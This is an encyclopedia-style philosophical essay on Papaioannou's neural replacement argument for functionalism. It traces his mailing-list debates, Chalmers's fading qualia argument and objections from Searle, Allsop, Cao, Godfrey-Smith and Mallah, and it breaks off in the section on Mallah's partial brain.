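# Stathis Papaioannou's neural replacement argument for functionalism

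## The argument in outline and where it comes from

In the philosophy of mind, Stathis Papaioannou uses his neural replacement argument to defend the view that what a person experiences depends on how the parts of the brain work together, and that the material of those parts matters only insofar as it affects what they do. He imagines surgeons replacing the neurons in someone's brain, one after another, with artificial parts that do the same job. The person goes on talking and acting as before. Papaioannou thinks her experience could not have gradually disappeared in the meantime, and he spent more than a decade arguing the point with people who disagreed.

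Papaioannou made the case in emails to two public mailing lists. Extropy-Chat is the successor of the Extropians list of the 1990s, whose members argued about life extension, machine intelligence and copying minds into computers. The Everything List is for people who take seriously the idea that all possible universes exist. Argand (2008), a physics teacher new to the list, mentioned some of its typical subjects in *joining*: the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and immortality.

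Papaioannou nearly always made the argument in reply to someone, so its wording varies with the opponent. On Extropy-Chat, Gordon Swobe defended the philosopher John Searle, who holds that a program only manipulates symbols by their form and that this is not enough for understanding. Papaioannou (2009), in *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, replied that his own brain only manipulates information, yet he feels that he understands things. Brent Allsop, on the same list, thinks that redness is a property of something physical in the brain. Allsop (2017), in *Theoretical Breakthrough?*, uses glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, as a placeholder for that physical thing, whatever it turns out to be.

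The other critics came from the Everything List. Craig Weinberg denied that inorganic parts could replace living ones, and in January 2013 compared the idea to swapping the bricks of the Taj Mahal for ripe bananas. Brent Meeker asked at what level of detail two brains have to match. Russell Standish saw nothing absurd in consciousness vanishing at a single replacement, as one last straw breaks a camel's back. Mallah (2009), in *The partial brain thought experiment*, discussed the published argument that Papaioannou was adapting and an attack on computationalism inspired by that argument.

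### The terms

*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how the red of a strawberry looks to you, as opposed to the wavelength of the light it reflects. A *zombie* behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. If it touches a hot stove, it yells, pulls its hand away and complains afterwards, but it feels no pain. A *partial zombie* is a conscious person who lacks some qualia but behaves normally and notices nothing missing. For example, a woman with no visual experience might still catch balls, describe paintings and sincerely say that her eyesight is fine.

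*Functional organisation* is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers specifies a functional organisation by listing the components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state and the whole system's output depend on the earlier states and the inputs. A traffic light has a simple one (green, amber, red, green again), which either clockwork or a microchip can run. A system has many such organisations, depending on how finely it is divided. At a very coarse grain, a brain is two hemispheres affecting each other. Chalmers needs a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he guesses that single neurons will suffice.

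*Functionalism* is the view that functional organisation determines what a system experiences, so a silicon brain organised like yours and facing the same strawberry would see the same red. *Computationalism* is the narrower view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, so an ordinary computer running an accurate simulation of your brain would have one. The distinction matters because the *artificial neuron* in this argument is any device that affects its neighbours exactly as the original neuron would have. It need not be digital, and it is unrelated to the units in machine-learning networks. To conclude that a computer could be conscious, the argument needs a further premise, that a computer can reproduce what neurons do. In December 2009 Papaioannou granted that a proper model might have to go down to the molecular level, but thought one should be possible unless something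 in the brain is fundamentally non-computable.

### Chalmers and the half-replaced brain

Chalmers was trying to break a stalemate. Critics of functionalism described systems that had the right organisation but were made of unlikely parts. Ned Block imagined the population of China acting out the functional organisation of a brain, and Searle imagined water pipes. Intuitively, such systems would feel nothing. Chalmers replied that it is just as hard to see why a hundred billion neurons should feel anything, and they do, so intuition can't settle the matter either way.

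Papaioannou assumes, for the sake of argument, that the critics are right and that a silicon duplicate of him, "Robot", has no experience. He then describes a series of intermediate stages between himself and Robot. First, a chip replaces one neuron, with tiny transducers converting the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back again. Next, a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they no longer need transducers between them. The silicon region grows, with biochemistry remaining only around its edge, until no biochemistry is left. If the glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, turn out to contribute to the brain's function, chips replace them as well. The functional organisation and the behaviour stay the same at every stage.

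Experience has to disappear somewhere along this series, either suddenly or gradually. In *sudden loss*, a single replacement eliminates a whole field of experience. Chalmers thinks this would require a brute jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. He calls *gradual loss* "fading qualia" and illustrates it with Joe, who is about halfway along the series.

Joe is at a basketball game. He says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, complains about the noise and reports a throbbing headache. In fact he experiences a faded pink, a distant rumble and a very mild twinge. Shades of red that he can tell apart in conversation look alike to him. Nothing is wrong with Joe's reasoning, since it is exactly the same as Chalmers's own, yet he is mistaken about almost everything he feels and has no way to find out. When experience fades in ordinary cases, such as falling asleep, people lose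 abilities along with it, but Joe has kept all of his.

Joe might secretly know that his experience is fading. Searle describes a patient in this position who wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support the new thought. The surviving neurons are a subset of those that supported the old beliefs and still work as before, and Searle in particular would not want to attribute the patient's horror to the chips. A defender of gradual loss must therefore accept either beliefs that don't depend on anything happening in the brain, or a rational, conscious person who is hugely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds both much harder to believe than the alternative, that Joe's experience of red never faded and that Robot has it too.

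Chalmers allows a continuum of cases and objects to what the middle cases would have to be like. His argument can resemble the old trick of proving that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a single grain never makes a difference, but it differs because he never says that one neuron is too small to matter.

Papaioannou did not claim to have invented the scenario, which he calls relatively familiar. Among the forerunners he lists is Cuda's *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985), which used neuron replacement against Searle. The title refers to the belief that a mind requires neurons. People also discussed the idea early on mailing lists. In November 1997, in the Extropians thread *Replacing neurons with chips*, one contributor considered whether a patient losing Searle's special "causal powers" would end up with something like blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they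 say they cannot see. In John K Clark's version, posted in a December 2000 thread called *Immortality*, the surgeon reveals after a hundred billion swaps that he has kept the old neurons and built a second brain out of them, which also insists that it is you.

### Papaioannou's five steps

In February 2017, during a long exchange with Allsop about neurotransmitters, Papaioannou reduced the argument to five lines, which Allsop quoted in a post of 21 February. In paraphrase:

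- **A.** A brain consists of parts.
- **B.** Every part affects, and responds to, the parts around it.
- **C.** Swap one part for a different one that deals with the neighbours just as the old one did, and the whole will behave as it did before.
- **D.** Suppose the old part was essential for qualia. Then the swap changes the qualia and leaves the behaviour alone.
- **E.** Now think through what it would mean for D to happen.

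Steps A to C are only about behaviour. A functionalist and an opponent could agree on all of them, and C is close to a truism if "just as the old one did" covers every effect that one part has on another. Whether any real device could meet that condition is a separate question. Step D adds the opponent's thesis that some particular material is necessary for qualia, and states what follows. In step E, the reader is asked to consider the person described in D, who is a partial zombie, and to see that something has gone badly wrong, rather than to accept a further premise. The argument depends almost entirely on this step, but the five-line version does not explain what is supposed to be wrong.

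Papaioannou's argument differs from Chalmers's in two ways. First, it does not need Robot or a long series of cases, because a single swap is enough if the part is large enough that its owner would notice losing it. Second, step D is about qualia *changing*, which includes reds turning into greens as well as reds vanishing. Chalmers says that the fading qualia argument cannot rule out the colour swap, and he devises a second thought experiment for it. He has a good reason, since a person with swapped colours who says that two shades differ is still right, and so is far less deluded than Joe. It is therefore far from obvious that step E is as damaging when colours are swapped as when they vanish.

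Papaioannou added that the argument is meant to show only that qualia cannot depend on one particular substrate or piece of physics, including glutamate, and that it does not address whether anyone can detect them.

### Implausible or self-contradictory

Chalmers says that there is arguably no contradiction in a being as wrong about itself as Joe. He objects that Joe conflicts with one of the best-attested facts about consciousness, that rational people who are paying attention can form reasonable judgements about what they feel. We can also conceive of a world without relativity, but that doesn't refute Einstein. So the conclusion that the right organisation brings experience with it applies only under our laws of nature. Chalmers calls this nonreductive functionalism, and it leaves room for the dualist idea that experience is something over and above the physical.

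Papaioannou makes a stronger claim. Replying to Standish in March 2010, he called the partial zombie self-contradictory because, if one were possible, a person could have been blind since waking this morning without anything being different, inside or out. By May 2021, in a message to Extropy-Chat, he was describing the whole argument as one from the definition of consciousness. *Can philosophers produce scientific knowledge?* (Resch, 2021) quotes that message in full.

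Chalmers had already considered what would follow if fading qualia were logically impossible. It might then be a matter of logic that *if* one system with a given organisation has certain experiences, every system with that organisation has them. It would remain an empirical fact that brains have experiences at all. Even the conditional claim requires that noticing differences in one's qualia be part of what qualia are, and Chalmers expects people to dispute this.

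The stronger claim is also easier to refute. A single coherent description of a partial zombie would refute Papaioannou's version but not Chalmers's, since Chalmers said only that such people are very unlikely to exist. However, Papaioannou can dismiss practical difficulties, because an opponent who wants to block the replacement has to show that it is logically impossible, so that, as Papaioannou put it in 2021, "not even a miracle could do it".

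Even if Papaioannou is right about partial zombies, someone who thinks complete zombies are possible can still suppose that a person turns into one all at once. Papaioannou noticed this gap in March 2010 and addressed it separately.

### The versions, from before 2006 to 2021

Papaioannou did not begin with the strong claim. His early post *where do copies come from?*, which seems to date from before May 2006, is mostly about how hard it would be to emulate a brain, because nearly every physical parameter of each neuron would matter, down to the atomic level, and small errors would grow as one neuron triggered the next. In *Searles' Fundamental Error*, Peaty (2007) replied in February 2007 to Papaioannou, who would be "almost as confident" that a direct analogue of the brain built from something else was conscious as that a human brain was. At that time, Papaioannou also thought intelligent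 beings with no inner life were conceivable, if unlikely.

A clear replacement argument appears on 27 August 2009, though the archives may well hold earlier ones. Meeker had imagined a doctor who rewires a brain so that its blue detectors set off some extra "frabjous" detectors before the patient says "Blue", which raised the question of whether the experience would be the same. Papaioannou (2009), in *Dreaming On*, answered that a patient for whom the sky looked frabjous would sooner or later be able to say so, and that a functionally perfect replacement therefore guarantees no change in experience, not even a vague feeling that something is off. As it stands, this begs the question, because it assumes that a change in experience must show up in what people can say, which is the very point opponents deny. The partial zombie, which does not appear in this post, later filled this gap in the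 argument.

Papaioannou had formulated the argument by March 2010, a few months after the quarrel with Swobe about Searle. In October 2013, he told Meeker that if a prosthesis replaced 99% of the neurons and the qualia changed, the remaining 1% would notice and behave abnormally. He said the same would be true if only one original neuron were left. Meeker objected that this seemed to imply that each neuron is conscious by itself. Papaioannou answered that the remaining neurons are part of a system, and that it is the system that notices.

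By 2017, when the argument was set out in five steps, other people were making it for Papaioannou. Allsop, who remained unconvinced, thanked a correspondent called James for putting "Stathis'" argument to him, in ever better forms, what seemed like hundreds of times over many years.

Four years later, in May 2021, Papaioannou put the argument to Allsop in a form that didn't involve neurons. In this version, the brain runs on magic from Zeus, and if different magic from Apollo could reproduce its behaviour, it would also reproduce its consciousness. Allsop (2021), in *Can philosophers produce scientific knowledge?*, objected that replacement still presupposes that neurons are independent units passing signals to one another, when consciousness might be more like a standing wave. Papaioannou answered that a standing wave must eventually have some effect on the muscles, and that anything else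 that reproduced this effect would also reproduce the consciousness. Resch, writing in support, said that functionalism requires computable physics and a brain containing finite information. Those are conditions for copying a brain on a computer, and the version with the two gods doesn't require them.

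## Replacing a neuron without changing behaviour

Steps A to C of the argument say that a brain carries on as before if a new part treats its neighbours just as the old one did. To see why, imagine two identical brains, one of which has just received a replacement neuron. Every other cell is in the same state in both. The replacement sends out the signals that the original would have sent, so its neighbours receive the same inputs in both brains and end up in the same next state. They then pass on the same signals, some of which come back to the replacement, and so on from moment to moment. The muscles of the tongue and hands receive the same impulses, so both people say and do the same things. (If neurons behave partly at random, the two people will drift apart, but no more than two copies of the original brain would, as long as the replacement gives each response with the right probability.)

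For this reasoning to work, the replacement must respond correctly to any input it might receive, not just to those someone has tested. Papaioannou (2017) holds in *Do digital computers feel?* that a component that leaves out any function of the old one is not functionally identical to it. Most of the objections are about whether a functionally identical component could exist.

### The engineer's neuron

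Papaioannou (2013), in *Digital Consciousness*, described how someone might build a replacement neuron. An engineer who knows nothing about philosophy wants to replace a neuron in the visual cortex, and he treats it as a machine, like a knee joint. He observes how it behaves under a wide range of conditions. He notes that a certain concentration of neurotransmitter makes it fire, and he records the shape and size of the electrical wave. The threshold for firing depends on the levels of sodium, potassium and calcium, the acidity, the temperature and the time since the neuron last fired. He uses these measurements to make a computer model, then uses the model to program an artificial neuron. The artificial neuron has sensors for all these quantities, and it stimulates its neighbours either electrically or by releasing neurotransmitter from a store. After installing it, he tests the network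 and adjusts the hardware and software until all his measurements are normal.

It matters that the engineer neither tries to copy experience nor knows how to. If the patient sees as well as ever afterwards, that can't be because the engineer deliberately added something to produce experience.

Researchers have already reproduced some of a neuron's electrical behaviour. *Artificial Neurons Fire in Life-Like Patterns* (The Scientist, 2019) reports that Alain Nogaret of the University of Bath and his colleagues modelled how a neuron fires and made silicon circuits that accurately mimic the electrical properties of nerve cells. In 2025, a team that included physicists at Loughborough University tuned a single artificial neuron to behave like visual, motor or pre-motor neurons. Papaioannou's engineer also has to match the chemistry and account for how neurons change with use. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith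 points out in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023) that neurons don't respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way. A fixed table of inputs and outputs would therefore be wrong within minutes, so the model has to include how the neuron learns.

Papaioannou came up with the engineer in reply to Swobe, who didn't see what an implant could prove. Swobe wrote that sunglasses also change what reaches the brain, and nobody thinks sunglasses are conscious. He also imagined having a calculator in his head, wired to the right neurons. It would give him correct answers, but he would have nothing to do with the calculations, just as if he held a calculator in his hand and pressed the buttons by thought.

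Papaioannou answered that Swobe's calculator was like a wheelchair given to someone with an arthritic knee. A wheelchair gets the person around but is nothing like walking, whereas an artificial joint feels close to a healthy knee. The calculator gives the rest of Swobe's brain an answer without the usual signals of having worked it out, so he would notice the difference and could tell people about it. A proper replacement would supply those signals too.

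The knee example illustrates well what counts as a replacement, but it can't show that replacing a piece of brain would preserve experience. A new knee feels right because the patient still has the brain that feels it. In 2012, Papaioannou said that replacing brain parts was the same in principle as replacing other body parts. Weinberg objected that you can't get a prosthetic head, because without a head there is no "you" there any more.

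Weinberg also thought that good enough acting would defeat the argument. In *Forget Zombies, Let's Talk Torture* (Weinberg, 2012), a prisoner faces torture until he becomes "one of them". He has a device that predicts what everyone in the room will do and supplies him with the perfect words, gestures and sobs. He convinces his captors that he has converted, although he hasn't. If outward behaviour can be perfect without the feelings that normally go with it, then a brain full of artificial neurons might also produce perfect behaviour without those feelings.

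Papaioannou replied that acting is top-down replacement, because an actor starts from the behaviour he wants and finds some way to produce it, while the surgeon's replacement is bottom-up because it starts from the parts. Meeker added that the replaced brain has to behave normally under any circumstances, whereas a prisoner who can stop acting will behave differently if he does. Weinberg answered that the prisoner might leave the device on autopilot forever.

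This last answer deals with Meeker's point, but not with Papaioannou's. Even if the prisoner never drops the act, his brain is doing different things from a convert's, because he hates his captors and is following a device. A convert's neurons would not fire in that pattern, so the two men differ in their functional organisation, and functionalism allows them to feel different things. However, Papaioannou sometimes invited this objection. In *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, Papaioannou (2022) says the argument shows that "qualia cannot be separated from behaviour". If "behaviour" means what an audience can see, the actor is a fair counterexample, but the argument needs it to mean how the parts behave towards one another.

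### Glutamate and glycine

In February 2017, Papaioannou considered a much smaller replacement, of one molecule and its receptor protein. Allsop's placeholder theory was that the neurotransmitter glutamate has the quality of redness and another, glycine, the quality of greenness. Papaioannou asked what would happen if glycine performed glutamate's function in someone looking at strawberries.

When a neuron fires, it releases neurotransmitter, which drifts to the next neuron and attaches to receptors, proteins that it fits roughly as a key fits a lock. Each receptor then changes shape and opens a channel, charged atoms flow through, and the voltage across the cell's membrane changes. If the voltage changes enough, a spike travels down the neuron and makes it release its own neurotransmitter.

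Suppose the first neuron releases glycine instead of glutamate and nothing else changes. The signal stops there, because glycine doesn't fit the second neuron's glutamate receptors. The signal also stops if the first neuron still releases glutamate but the second has glycine receptors instead, because glutamate doesn't fit those. (The two systems do seem to be well separated. In *Glycine receptors are not directly modulated by glutamate, AP5 or NMDA*, Aubrey and Sheipouri found no direct effect of glutamate on glycine receptors.) But if you change both the transmitter and the receptors, the second neuron fires exactly when it would have fired before. So do all the neurons after it, including the ones that move the mouth, so the patient still says that the strawberries look as red as they did yesterday.

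Papaioannou specified that the new receptors must open channels similar to those the old ones opened. Natural glycine receptors mostly let in chloride, which usually makes a neuron less likely to fire, so he would need specially designed ones. He would also need to replace whatever clears glutamate away after use, and anything else in the brain that responds to it. None of this looks impossible in principle. Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of Extropy-Chat, later suggested a less drastic version, also with nothing digital in it, in which a genetically engineered brain uses the mirror-image form of glutamate, with an enzyme to produce it and receptors redesigned to fit it.

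Allsop thought the swap was a trick. He described a simplified brain in which one synapse represents red with glutamate, another represents green with glycine, and a "binding" neuron is aware of both and fires when they are different. After the swap, both synapses use glycine. Yet Papaioannou says the binding neuron fires as before, signalling a difference between two things that are now the same. According to Allsop, this removes the ability a brain needs to tell redness from greenness.

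Papaioannou asked Allsop to point to the step in the chain of events where something would go differently. The answer depends on what the binding neuron detects. If it responds only to which channels open and when, it still does its job after the swap, and it was never comparing glutamate with glycine. If it responds to glutamate itself, through some effect that doesn't go via the receptors, then Allsop is right that it would fire differently. But in that case Papaioannou has left out one of glutamate's effects, and a proper replacement would have to reproduce that as well. Either way, we don't get a part that affects its neighbours normally while the brain's behaviour changes.

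Allsop had earlier accused the argument of a fallacy, but in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience* (2022) he takes a clearer position. He predicts that the substitution will fail because no substitute will ever have the same effects as the original. He says that nothing else in the universe has the redness quality, so the person must be able to report the change as soon as the first bit of the original is replaced. Allsop also said that the argument assumes that neurons only do what logic gates do. Smigrodzki corrected him, explaining that the substitute can work in any way, provided that the rest of the brain works as it did.

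### Does experience drive the neurons?

Swobe had made a similar bet in December 2009, with a better reason. Papaioannou had supposed, for the sake of argument, that consciousness was located in the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. He said an artificial neuron would then have to simulate the mitochondria to behave normally. Swobe saw a contradiction in this. If something in the mitochondria produces experience, and experience affects what people do, then experience must affect what neurons do. On Searle's view, a program that simulates mitochondria produces no experience, so the artificial neurons would lack one of the causes of normal firing and would misfire. Swobe wrote that Papaioannou had "short-circuited the feedback loop between experience and behavior".

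Swobe added that the experiment might suit an epiphenomenalist, who thinks that experience has no effects on behaviour, but Searle is not one, and neither are most people. If I say "ouch" because I feel pain, a device that removes the pain ought to affect whether I say it. Swobe also thought that nobody could prove anything with imaginary neurons, because science knew far too little about the physical basis of consciousness. For example, nobody could say what happened in George Foreman's brain when Muhammad Ali knocked him out.

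Papaioannou replied, "I think you've finally understood the problem." If experience makes neurons do something that no computation could reproduce, computerised neurons will fail. But this requires uncomputable physics in the brain, which means that no step-by-step procedure, however long, could predict what the neurons will do next.

Suppose that the feeling of pain is a process in the mitochondria and makes a neuron fire sooner. If that process follows laws that a computer can calculate, the computer can work out how much sooner and make the artificial neuron fire at that time, without feeling any pain. This calculation replaces the original feedback loop. So Swobe can say both that experience causes behaviour and that a program has no experience, but to conclude that the program will produce the wrong behaviour, he also has to claim that nobody could calculate the effects of experience.

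Searle, whom Swobe was defending, rejects that further claim. Papaioannou quoted a passage in which Searle says that a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or airline flights over Latin America. Searle relies on Church's thesis, that a computer can carry out anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. He thinks a simulation lacks a mind. In his terms, "weak AI", in which a computer behaves intelligently, is possible, but "strong AI", in which running the program is enough for a mind, is not. If Swobe is right about the misfiring neurons, both are impossible.

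That would be awkward for Searle. In his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect Chinese answers by following a program. This scenario would be impossible if no program could produce such answers. Searle's account of neuron replacement, in which the patient goes blind while his voice carries on as normal, also assumes that the chips work.

Swobe didn't have to accept Searle's concession, since Church's thesis is about processes that we can describe as a series of steps, and it can't show that everything in the brain is one of them. In January 2010 he more or less rejected the concession. He imagined a surgeon treating a man with damage to Wernicke's area, a region involved in understanding language. The artificial neurons don't cure him, so the surgeon operates again and makes the man's problems with meaning worse. Swobe thought that the surgeon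 might eventually keep him walking, but perhaps "semantically brain-dead". Papaioannou agreed that one can consistently deny that the artificial neurons would work. He regarded it as a scientific question whether the brain uses uncomputable physics, and said that the standard scientific view is that it doesn't.

The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known defender of the view that the brain is uncomputable. He thinks neither weak nor strong AI is possible, and speculates that an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity plays a role inside cells and will turn out to be uncomputable. Papaioannou said there was no evidence for this, but that it was at least consistent.

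Even if Penrose is right that the brain relies on exotic physics that ordinary computers cannot simulate, Papaioannou thinks this would undermine only computationalism. Each artificial neuron could contain a hypercomputer, a machine that uses that physics in its calculations. The neurons would then behave normally again, and the rest of the argument for functionalism would still hold. Meeker suspected that this was a tautology, because if the brain turns out not to be computable in the ordinary sense, we can always invent some "X-computable" that covers whatever it does.

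Meeker has a point about the word, but functionalism doesn't depend on the word. It needs two different things that have the same effects on their neighbours, whether or not anyone would say that either of them computes. The mirror-image glutamate brain is a better example than the hypercomputer, because we have some idea of how to make it. Functionalism does risk becoming a tautology if the exotic process can occur in only one kind of material, because it would then be true of brains made of that material and there would be nothing else it could apply to.

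This is also the best version of the view that Swobe and Allsop share. If experience has effects that nothing else can have, a replacement cannot reproduce the neuron's behaviour, and the argument's starting assumption is false. But this is a strong claim, because it requires the brain to contain neurons whose firing we could not explain or imitate by any means that left out the experience. Neither Swobe nor Allsop offered an example.

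### How exact does the copy have to be?

Meeker also raised a more practical worry in October 2013, asking about a patient who was slightly different after the operation, or different only in rare circumstances, such as inside an MRI scanner. He thought such differences very likely. He was willing to agree with Papaioannou about a device that reproduced the inputs and outputs in all circumstances and with very high fidelity, but an engineer would not actually deliver such a device.

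Godfrey-Smith goes further. He thinks a perfect functional duplicate in a different material doesn't really make sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process takes a millisecond longer, or two processes are slightly less synchronised, what the system does has changed. These small differences add up as the surgeons replace more neurons, so we have no reason to think that experience stays the same.

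Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers answers this by pointing out that biological systems are noisy. The same neuron, run twice, would give slightly different results within some band. An artificial neuron's results only have to fall within that band, since the original might have given the same ones. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also keep changing as a result of their own activity, so comparing single operations misses how the differences compound over time.

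He is probably right that a long series of replacements would not leave a person exactly as she would have been. But the timing of activity in ordinary brains also varies by milliseconds, with fever or coffee for example, and this doesn't make anyone blind. If the differences grow large, they will show up in what the patient says and does, and the surgeon will not have done what Papaioannou asked. If they stay small, someone who thinks that vision has disappeared must explain how such a small change in function could accompany such a large loss. However, the argument can't rule out small changes in experience that accompany small changes in function.

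There are also more specific reasons to doubt that silicon could do what a neuron does. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that neurons do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical signals, and that evolution has tied the way they process information to the way they stay alive. For example, nitric oxide is a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so a neuron can use it to affect the inside of cells it has no connection to. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, list other things a replacement would have to match, including tens of thousands of ion channels in each membrane, blood flow, the influence of glial cells, and slow changes that build up inside a cell without making it fire. They think matching all this would probably take another biological neuron.

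The first artificial neuron could presumably release and sense nitric oxide, much as the engineer's device releases neurotransmitter from a store. It would be harder to work out what the gas would have done inside the cell it replaced, along with everything else that would have happened there. Cao notes how much computation it takes to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. A simulation might be possible in theory but impossible in the time and space available. This matters for Papaioannou's use of Searle because a weather simulation can run at any speed, but an implant has to keep up with the neurons next to it.

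Replacing a bigger piece would make this somewhat easier, because only the effects at its border would have to match. Papaioannou had suggested in December 2009 that the whole of Wernicke's area could be entirely robotic inside, as long as it appeared normal to the surrounding tissue. But the border is still large, and the device would have to learn and react like the tissue it replaced.

It may well be impossible to replace a human brain with silicon, neuron by neuron, without changing how it works. If so, we can't use the argument to show that a silicon copy of you would be conscious, because there could be no such copy. This would not refute the argument, because Papaioannou concluded in 2009 only that *if* it is possible to duplicate the behaviour of neural tissue, the experience comes with it. Cao says that her case is likewise compatible with Chalmers's conclusion, because he leaves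 open which materials can have the right organisation. She is a functionalist herself, and thinks a sufficiently fine-grained functionalism leads towards the view that minds like ours need biology.

The doubts about silicon also do little to help Allsop. When glycine replaces glutamate, the cells remain alive, with their nitric oxide, blood supply and glia. The engineers only have to match the effects of one molecule, and if they can, the argument fully applies to glutamate, whatever we decide about chips. It also applies to any other ingredient of the brain that has a working substitute, but we can't learn anything from it about an ingredient that has no possible substitute.

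Block is often listed with Cao and Godfrey-Smith, but his main objection is that unchanged behaviour, even if the surgeons achieve it perfectly, does not show that experience is unchanged. In a 2025 paper, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* summarises, he suggests that consciousness might depend not just on the brain's computations but also on the biological processes that carry them out, possibly including the chemical part of its electrochemical signalling. The blog replies, much as Papaioannou does, that if these processes affect behaviour, they do so through some mechanism, and something else could play the same part in it. Block doesn't need to dispute that. In an earlier exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, he mentioned diffusing neurotransmitters and other obstacles to making the chips, but then assumed for his objection that the replacement would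 work.

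## Why experience is said not to fade gradually

Suppose that while you slept, surgeons replaced your visual cortex with an artificial one that sends the rest of your brain exactly the signals your own tissue would have sent. If seeing requires living neurons, you woke up blind this morning. Yet you got dressed, spotted a stain on your shirt and read this paragraph without suspecting that anything was wrong.

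This possibility underlies Papaioannou's complaint to Standish, on 16 March 2010, that partial zombies are self-contradictory. An eye test wouldn't reveal the blindness, and neither would staring at a strawberry and concentrating on how red it looks. Zombie vision would then be as good as ordinary vision, objectively and subjectively, so we may as well call it ordinary vision.

However, "subjectively" can refer either to how things feel to you or to what you believe about how they feel. Zombie vision matches ordinary vision in the second sense, because you are just as sure that you can see. Someone who thinks that seeing requires living neurons will say that it doesn't match in the first sense, because only ordinary vision feels like anything. To rule this out, Papaioannou also needs the premise that people can always detect a difference this large in how things feel to them. He treats this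 premise as part of what "experience" means.

This premise is harder to accept about pain. Chalmers remarks that things are not all bad for Joe, his half-replaced man, who complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. The remark makes sense. If you had to choose between a real migraine and a zombie migraine, in which you would groan and take painkillers but feel nothing, you would probably choose the zombie migraine, even though you would spend the evening convinced that your head was splitting. If that is the better choice, the two migraines differ in a way that you could not detect at the time. Papaioannou would have to say that they are the same.

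### What the remaining neurons could notice

Papaioannou's October 2013 version, in which the last 1% of the original neurons would notice a change, began as a reply to Pierz, another member of the Everything List. Pierz imagined aliens who build an artificial person to fool us. Its computer is far more powerful than a human brain and has qualia that no human has imagined, yet it talks exactly like a human. Papaioannou replied by imagining the alien technology installed in a human brain a little at a time. He argued that if a prosthesis replacing 1% of the brain had different qualia, the person would notice and start to behave differently. But the prosthesis sends the normal signals to the rest of the brain, so the person's behaviour can't change.

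Meeker asked how the owner could compare his red now with his red before. Papaioannou replied that someone who became colour-blind would fail a colour test, or would say that colours looked different whenever the prosthesis came online. If the colour-blindness made no difference of any kind, it wouldn't really be a change. He added that, for all he knew, his own reds and greens swapped every Wednesday. He didn't notice and didn't care, so he wouldn't care if a prosthesis did the same. This is a weaker claim than the one he made to Standish, because here he allows that something might be happening on Wednesdays and claims only that it wouldn't matter.

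It isn't clear what "notice" means in this argument. The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before. If noticing is something that neurons do, such as firing in a new pattern that leads the patient to say "that's odd", then these neurons can't notice anything. That follows from steps A to C whether the patient's vision has survived, faded or turned into a smell. So the fact that nobody notices anything is evidence about experience only if we already know that a change in experience always changes how neurons fire. But that is more or less the functionalist claim, so on this reading Papaioannou has assumed his conclusion.

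Alternatively, noticing might be purely a feeling. The patient could then feel his sight slipping away while all his neurons fired as normal. This reading doesn't assume functionalism, but it doesn't support Papaioannou's argument either, because a feeling that has no effect on any neuron can't change how anyone behaves.

Chalmers offers a way between the two. He says that Joe judges his experience to be vivid "on a functional construal of judgment", meaning that what Joe believes depends on how his brain works. We can then argue that the patient still believes she can see, because her brain works as it did before. She is also rational, alert and paying attention, and such people aren't completely wrong about whether they can see, so she can see. Neither premise includes the claim that function determines experience. You could accept the first, that beliefs depend on how the brain works,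 because it holds for ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is in France, without having any opinion about qualia.

This is a better argument than the one about the remaining 1%, and it doesn't beg the question. But an opponent can now reject either premise.

### Searle's blind patient

Searle describes a patient who is going blind while his voice calmly reports a red object. The patient's beliefs change, but his brain goes on working as before. Papaioannou quoted the passage, from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), to Swobe in January 2010. Searle writes that as the silicon spreads through your brain, you find "to your total amazement" that you are losing control of what you do. Your experience eventually shrinks to nothing, and nobody else finds out.

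Papaioannou replied that this is possible only if the patient "is doing his thinking with something other than his brain". Searle can't accept that, because he has always held that the brain does the thinking and that there is no immaterial soul.

Searle might answer that the patient's brain has changed, since part of it is now silicon. But Chalmers argued that the surviving neurons work as before, and that Searle wouldn't want to credit the chips with the new thought. Papaioannou's reply is therefore good, at least against someone who shares Searle's view of the brain.

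Papaioannou told Swobe that Searle believes this is what would happen, but Searle seems to be exploring what might happen rather than predicting it. He writes "We imagine that your conscious experience slowly shrinks to nothing", and he calls the result more depressing "than last time", so he had already described at least one happier outcome. The objection applies either way, because he would still be allowing that a person could have a new thought while their neurons went on as before.

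Searle could avoid this objection by leaving out the patient's horror. The patient would go blind but believe that he could see, and he would have full control of his voice when he said so. He would then be a partial zombie, and Papaioannou's point about thinking without a brain wouldn't apply to him.

A dualist can also reply that the patient's beliefs disappear along with her experience as the chips go in. Mallah points out that dualists usually think a complete zombie has no beliefs, only behaviour that looks as if beliefs were behind it. The patient is then not badly mistaken about her own mind, because she no longer has the beliefs that would be mistaken. This reply is reasonable when chips have replaced half of the whole brain, but it works less well when they replace only the visual cortex, because the neurons she uses to form beliefs are all still in place and working normally.

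### Mallah's partial brain

Mallah rejects the other premise, that a conscious person can't be so wrong about what she experiences. In the paper that Standish and Papaioannou were discussing in March 2010, he imagines removing parts of a brain without replacing them. At the cut edges, the remaining neurons receive exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. This would normally take an absurd coincidence, but while it lasts, the remaining parts work just as they did before.

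Mallah thinks consciousness can't stay the same as more and more of the brain is removed, and that it is implausible for it to vanish suddenly. So there must be less and less of it. The remaining part of the brain can't detect the loss, because nothing in its own workings has changed.

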